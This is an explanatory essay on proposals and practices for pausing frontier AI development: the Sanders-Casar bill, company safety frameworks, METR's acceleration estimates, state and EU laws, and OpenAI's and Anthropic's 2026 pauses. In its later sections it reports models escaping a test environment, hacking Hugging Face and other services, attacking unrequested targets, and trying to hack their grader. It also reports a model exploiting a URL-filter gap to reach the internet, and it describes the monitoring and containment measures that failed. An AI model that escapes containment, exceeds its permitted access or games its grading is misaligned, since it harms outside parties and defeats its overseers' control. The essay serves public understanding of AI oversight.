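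Lawmakers have since taken up both texts. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The bill would have limited the growth of computing power, but companies could have kept training on the chips they had. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Few such bills become law without the government's support.

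### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

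The definition of superintelligence therefore matters a great deal. Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman was right, that definition could have covered a product already on sale. The sponsors seem to have tightened the wording before they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is harder to test for.

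The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The cluster of 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would reach that total in about two weeks. The threshold is below Epoch AI's outside estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the bill would stop some training runs that the 2023 letter would have allowed. The DeepSeek figure comes from applying the usual formula to its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

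| Model | Released | Training operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

DeepSeek V3 performed about as well as much larger models when it came out, so efficient developers could build fairly capable systems under the limit. The pause's effect would also depend heavily on whether it covered further training of existing models. Moonshot needed only about three months of such training to make Kimi K3 far better at hacking.

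The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

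These conditions for ending the pause are clearer than those in the 2025 statement, but they have little to do with alignment. The department could be fully staffed before anyone knows how to make the next model safe. An administration could end the pause early by quickly writing lax rules if it disliked the law, or prolong it by taking years to write them if it liked the law. The bill's effect on alignment would depend mostly on what the department required before issuing a charter.

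Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

### Would it outlaw models already in use?

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six. They include the ability to:

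- automate AI research and development, or greatly speed it up
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions.

*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that leading models already have some of these traits. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, and it would count internal use as deployment. The sponsors' press release said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would ban the leading laboratories' main products. *Reason* also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

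Going by the text, the criticism looks right. "Possess" would seem to cover anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model that is good at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The deception trait could also cover much weaker systems. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, was tiny by current standards but still misled other players.

Casar replied to a broader version of this worry when he introduced the bill. He said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He also argued that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Neither point explains why the list of traits is so broad. There is a better defence in the sponsors' summary. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to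 keep a model after fixing it. But Moonshot's attempt to remove Kimi's hacking ability left most of it in place, so developers might be unable to fix many models.

Some supporters would not see a ban on current models as a mistake. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that will prefer a law that covers too many systems to one that covers too few.

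The bill has also failed to win over some potential allies. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 letter, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies only to the United States.

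His second objection is serious. The best Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and staffing a department and writing its rules would probably take longer than that. Without new American models to distil, Chinese developers would slow down somewhat but not stop, and the bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to deal with them. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Such an agreement would need its own means of enforcement, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

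### A narrower bill, and what the public wants

The act had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. A much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was announced on the same day. It has a sponsor from each party and would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, as Common Dreams reports.

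Casar has since suggested something between the two. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. Casar said in an interview that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans.

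A narrower bill would avoid a fight over a new cabinet department, leave most uses of AI alone, and target the process that most worries people such as Amodei. But Casar has not yet said how it would work. When asked, he pointed to the September bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments, so the law would have to set a limit on how much models may help.

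Opinion polls suggest that voters would accept some kind of slowdown. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that about half of American adults supported a pause like the one in the letter, while a quarter opposed it. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

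The institute's poll deserves some caution because the institute was about to publish its own statement, and because hardly anyone objects to waiting until something is proven safe. The Gallup result is more informative because Gallup mentioned a downside in its question. None of the pollsters asked people whether they would give up a chatbot they already use, which the September bill might require. All three polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which have probably made people more worried.

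### The moratorium that scientists kept

Biologists once voluntarily stopped a promising line of research. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had earlier planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

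In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

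This is the precedent that advocates of an AI pause most want to repeat, but several things made it easier to achieve. Few laboratories could do the work at the time, and most of their leaders knew one another. Some of those leaders had signed the letter and so promised to stop their own experiments. One signatory, Stanley Cohen, supplied other laboratories with a loop of DNA they needed for this work, and made them promise in writing not to use it for the riskiest experiments. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a small number of laboratories, perhaps even fewer, so the number of laboratories does not by itself explain why the 2023 letter failed, but most of the leaders of those laboratories did not sign it.

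Little money was also at stake when biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. A biologist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but nobody was selling a product made with the technique. Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976. A year later, a university team in San Francisco that was racing to copy the gene for insulin admitted using a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, though it said it had destroyed the material. If commercial pressure could strain the rules that early, it is not surprising that AI companies with products to sell ignored the 2023 open letter.

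Public funders gave the biologists' rules some force. The NIH paid for much of the research in the United States and could withdraw a laboratory's grants. Its guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, many of whom want faster progress. Governments could still put pressure on these developers if they chose to, for example by controlling chips or issuing the kind of order that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

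The biologists also knew what would end their moratorium. Their letter covered specific experiments and called for official guidelines and a conference, which took place seven months later. The danger was fairly easy to study. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH's standard for such strains was that no more than one in 100 million bacteria should keep the foreign DNA alive in the wild. Researchers could test a strain against that number and resume their experiments. AI developers have no comparable number for alignment, so a government that wanted evidence before ending a pause would first have to decide what to measure.

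## Company policies and laws that set conditions on training

Since 2023, AI companies have tried to set their own conditions for continuing development, and the European Union, California and New York have written some of them into law. A company's safety framework specifies a dangerous capability in advance and what the company must do if a model acquires it. In principle, this gives developers a reason to stop and a way to know when to resume, both of which the 2023 open letter lacked.

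### How a capability threshold works

The company first describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards, such as better security for the weights. Under the strictest policies, it may not train or release the model until those safeguards are ready. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, because someone who doubts a capability will ever arrive loses little by promising to respond to it.

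The testing is hard to get right. If a danger could arise during training, a test of the finished model comes too late. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a buffer, with tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods). Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best one. Without these techniques, a test can miss an ability that users later find.

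### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and includes a threshold for AI that automates research. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research, partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy. There are two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires that:

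- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models
- the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

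Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in an ordinary year and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if effective compute grows 81-fold in a single year.

If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a speed-up like this implies for the researchers. They need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, so she uses a simple model in which both matter equally:

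speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling the speed without extra compute for experiments requires 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The model is very rough, but it shows why AI could make researchers several times more productive without bringing a company to the threshold.

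Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and to pursue ambitious security research, which it had already begun by April. An outside expert has to review its reports on all this, but neither the review nor the other measures stop a training run.

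### What became of the promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. The first, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. One of the earlier versions also barred the company from storing a model that had passed a threshold unless the required protections were in place.

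On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But it admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

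Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may drop this promise once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

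Anthropic's promises do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases they do not cover, but it has not committed to doing so.

The second promise resembles the better outcome in Carlsmith's two-country example, where each side waits because it expects the other to. It is arguably more realistic than a promise to stop alone. But it depends on strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive laboratory could be enough to void it. The old promise was weak for a different reason, because the company that made it could rewrite it, and did.

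### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the research threshold. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could replace researchers.

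From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

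METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
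| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The threshold is 2, so the index alone is not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure in the last row is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025.

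Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but withholding the evidence also benefits a company with trade secrets. Public models are a poor substitute for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), warns that the capabilities that matter for AI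 research are also getting harder to measure.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought the public wording understated the acceleration.

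"Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean a much lower number. The difference matters because Anthropic's obligations begin at a threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low on 15 July, the date the report covered, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

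### What meeting the threshold changed

Anthropic announced its decision in the paperwork for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of that paperwork. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

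A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. Acting on a forecast also makes sense, because test scores can show that research has sped up only once that research is done. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

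So far the declaration has had few visible consequences. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. The planned logging, security work and alignment assessments now apply, but it is unclear whether either promise to delay does. OpenAI's models are too close to Anthropic's for the company to have clear evidence of a lasting lead, and nobody has shown that every competitor is safe.

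It is unclear whether the rule on outside review applies yet. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not apply yet. The next risk report, due by February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

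The threshold led to a public warning and gave outsiders a rare look inside the company. Under the current policy, the finding mostly leads to more monitoring and reports, whereas the 2023 policy might have required the company to stop training.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability in dangerous fields. If a model reaches High, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

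Astra was the first model to reach Critical, as OpenAI had suspected it might. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards against misuse, along with alignment checks and monitoring, and released the model two days later.

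OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still scored Critical after accounting for safeguards. The 2025 version requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it can end the halt by writing the standard. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic's policy similarly depends on what its competitors do.

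OpenAI sets its threshold for self-improving AI much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical level is reached only when AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The same acceleration could therefore require Anthropic to respond but not OpenAI.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by the summer OpenAI was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime.

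### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. The company called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI models are harder to analyse, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents of misalignment. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was using safety cases in managing its models, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

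In a safety case, a developer starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to do such harm, that it could not get out of its test environment, that monitors would catch it if it tried, or that it would not try.

Claims about what a model can't do are the easiest to support, but they stop being true as models improve. Astra's hacking ability already rules out some of them. The developer then has to rely more on containment and on showing that the model would not try to cause harm. Having to show the latter, which is a claim about alignment, would push a company to do alignment research as well as adding filters.

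The evidence for safety may be unreliable. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator.

### Four laws compared

Only governments can make these conditions binding on every developer. Europe and two American states now have laws on frontier models, and a stricter California bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024.

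| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 and $100 million in cost |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Safety plan and means of shutdown before training; audits |
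| Enforcer | European Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| Can it stop a training run? | Not directly | No | No | Yes, through a court |

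The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can try to show that it does not. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, which can make a training run much less profitable. But the Act has little effect on a company that trains a model in America and never offers it in Europe.

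California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news site TensorFeed. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

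SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a voluntary promise to pause could become a legal duty. But the fines are small ($1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million or more), and the rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A company might also break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law, because its legal obligations may be handled in a separate document. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers the company's duties under the Californian and European laws, and applies mainly to models it has released, with some coverage of internal ones.

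SB 1047 was the only one of the four to set conditions before training began. A developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the weights and a way to shut the model down completely, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce these. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but mostly requires disclosure. Proposals in Congress to restrict AI that improves itself would go further than any of the laws now in force.

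### Why compute thresholds age

Newsom's objection gets stronger with time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match a given model after t years is:

compute needed = original compute / 3^t

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek V3 came out 1.75 years later. The formula predicts that by then a developer could have matched GPT-4 with 2 × 10^25 / 3^1.75, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeded, and was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests.

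At this rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP to train will take only 10^25 about two years later. If AI raises yearly gains from threefold to 27-fold, as in the example of doubled progress above, this drop takes a little over eight months, and legislatures rarely revise laws that fast.

Distillation makes the problem worse. In DeepSeek's demonstration with R1, training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, if the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, and the total is still below the threshold when the Qwen model's original pretraining is included. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold, but this amount is too small to bring the total over it.

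As chips get cheaper and training runs get larger, more developers exceed a fixed compute threshold each year, including some whose models are far from the frontier. Raising the threshold exempts those developers, but it also exempts more small, capable models. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law, and California by requiring officials to review its definitions every year.

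However, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, an advantage that is hard to replace. A compute threshold is probably best used as a simple first filter to pick out developers for closer examination, with capability tests used to determine what they have to do next. Someone would still have to keep the tests up to date.

### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an industry standards body take on work of this kind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists his essay, *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, alongside a statement signed by more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies calling for an international effort to develop tools to manage the speed of AI development. OpenAI has offered to work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards,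 with or without government support, and has asked Congress for mandatory national rules tied to capability. It backs California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

A standards body could fix some of the problems described here. It could give companies a common definition of dangerous acceleration, so that Anthropic and OpenAI would respond to the same evidence at more similar points. It could also update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about competitors, which the body might supply if it also inspected its members.

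Companies that set up their own AI standards body might write easy rules for themselves, and a careless developer could stay out, or leave when a rule became expensive. American stockbrokers have a private regulator, FINRA, that can fine its members and expel them. These penalties work largely because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong, so an expelled firm loses its business. An AI standards body without similar legal backing could tell a member to stop a training run, but the member could resign and continue the run.

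## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in 2026, though no law or standards body required it. OpenAI interrupted training in the summer and again in late September, and Anthropic put off a large run in November. Each pause was fairly short and affected only part of the company's work. In September the heads of the leading American developers also agreed publicly that the industry should slow down, and they were sued for it within days.

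### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

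A second reason to slow down emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's safety framework already required a halt at that level. Astra had played no part in the July attack.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued, along with other research and work on customer products. Fortune reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

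Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to study how its models behaved in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and collect more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a numerical threshold for this evidence, so outsiders could not tell how close it was to resuming.

Much of the work during the pause went into containment. OpenAI isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and began using its own models to attack these barriers to find weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute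 as the work it covers.

OpenAI also improved the systems that score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that they would catch more unsafe actions, and trained models to be more honest about what they had done. Advocates of a pause hope it will be used for this kind of work, but OpenAI did not publish measurements with the announcement to show whether the changes had worked.

Outsiders learned a fair amount about the July incident because METR investigated it. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) also reports that an official confirmed OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay Astra's release. But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

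### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in the Hugging Face incident, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The incident did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

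Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He called this "pacing the frontier" and stressed that it did not mean halting training.

The first step is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. An ordinary auditor usually sees what a company chooses to hand over. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step whether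 or not its rivals did.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, even though it is difficult to check that everyone complies. Amodei does not think the steps have to happen strictly in this order.

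The second step is limited without the third. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers who have not slowed down will overtake them. He later wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A six-week delay by all of them would therefore use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one.

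Three of his main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence:

- At 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published the essay.
- About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote, "Dario is right."
- At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier.
- At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that the details needed working through.

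Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In an interview released the same day, he ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a longer statement in which Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards and, like Amodei, distinguished pacing from stopping. In their posts, Musk and Hassabis expressed support but did not commit their companies to anything. None of the four said what rate of progress would be slow enough.

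### OpenAI's second pause

Eight days later, one of OpenAI's research models got onto the internet while practising search tasks during training. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter for web addresses and reached a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause did not cover its less capable models. This pause was much broader than the one in the summer, although the incident seems to have been much less harmful.

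OpenAI stopped so much because the incident undermined its argument that the training was safe. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was now false, and other runs could have had the same gap. The safety case was useful because OpenAI had written down what it was relying on and could see when that failed. But the incident is also a reason to be cautious about trusting safety cases. In August, OpenAI had described new controls meant to keep risky jobs off the internet, and an agent reached it about a month later.

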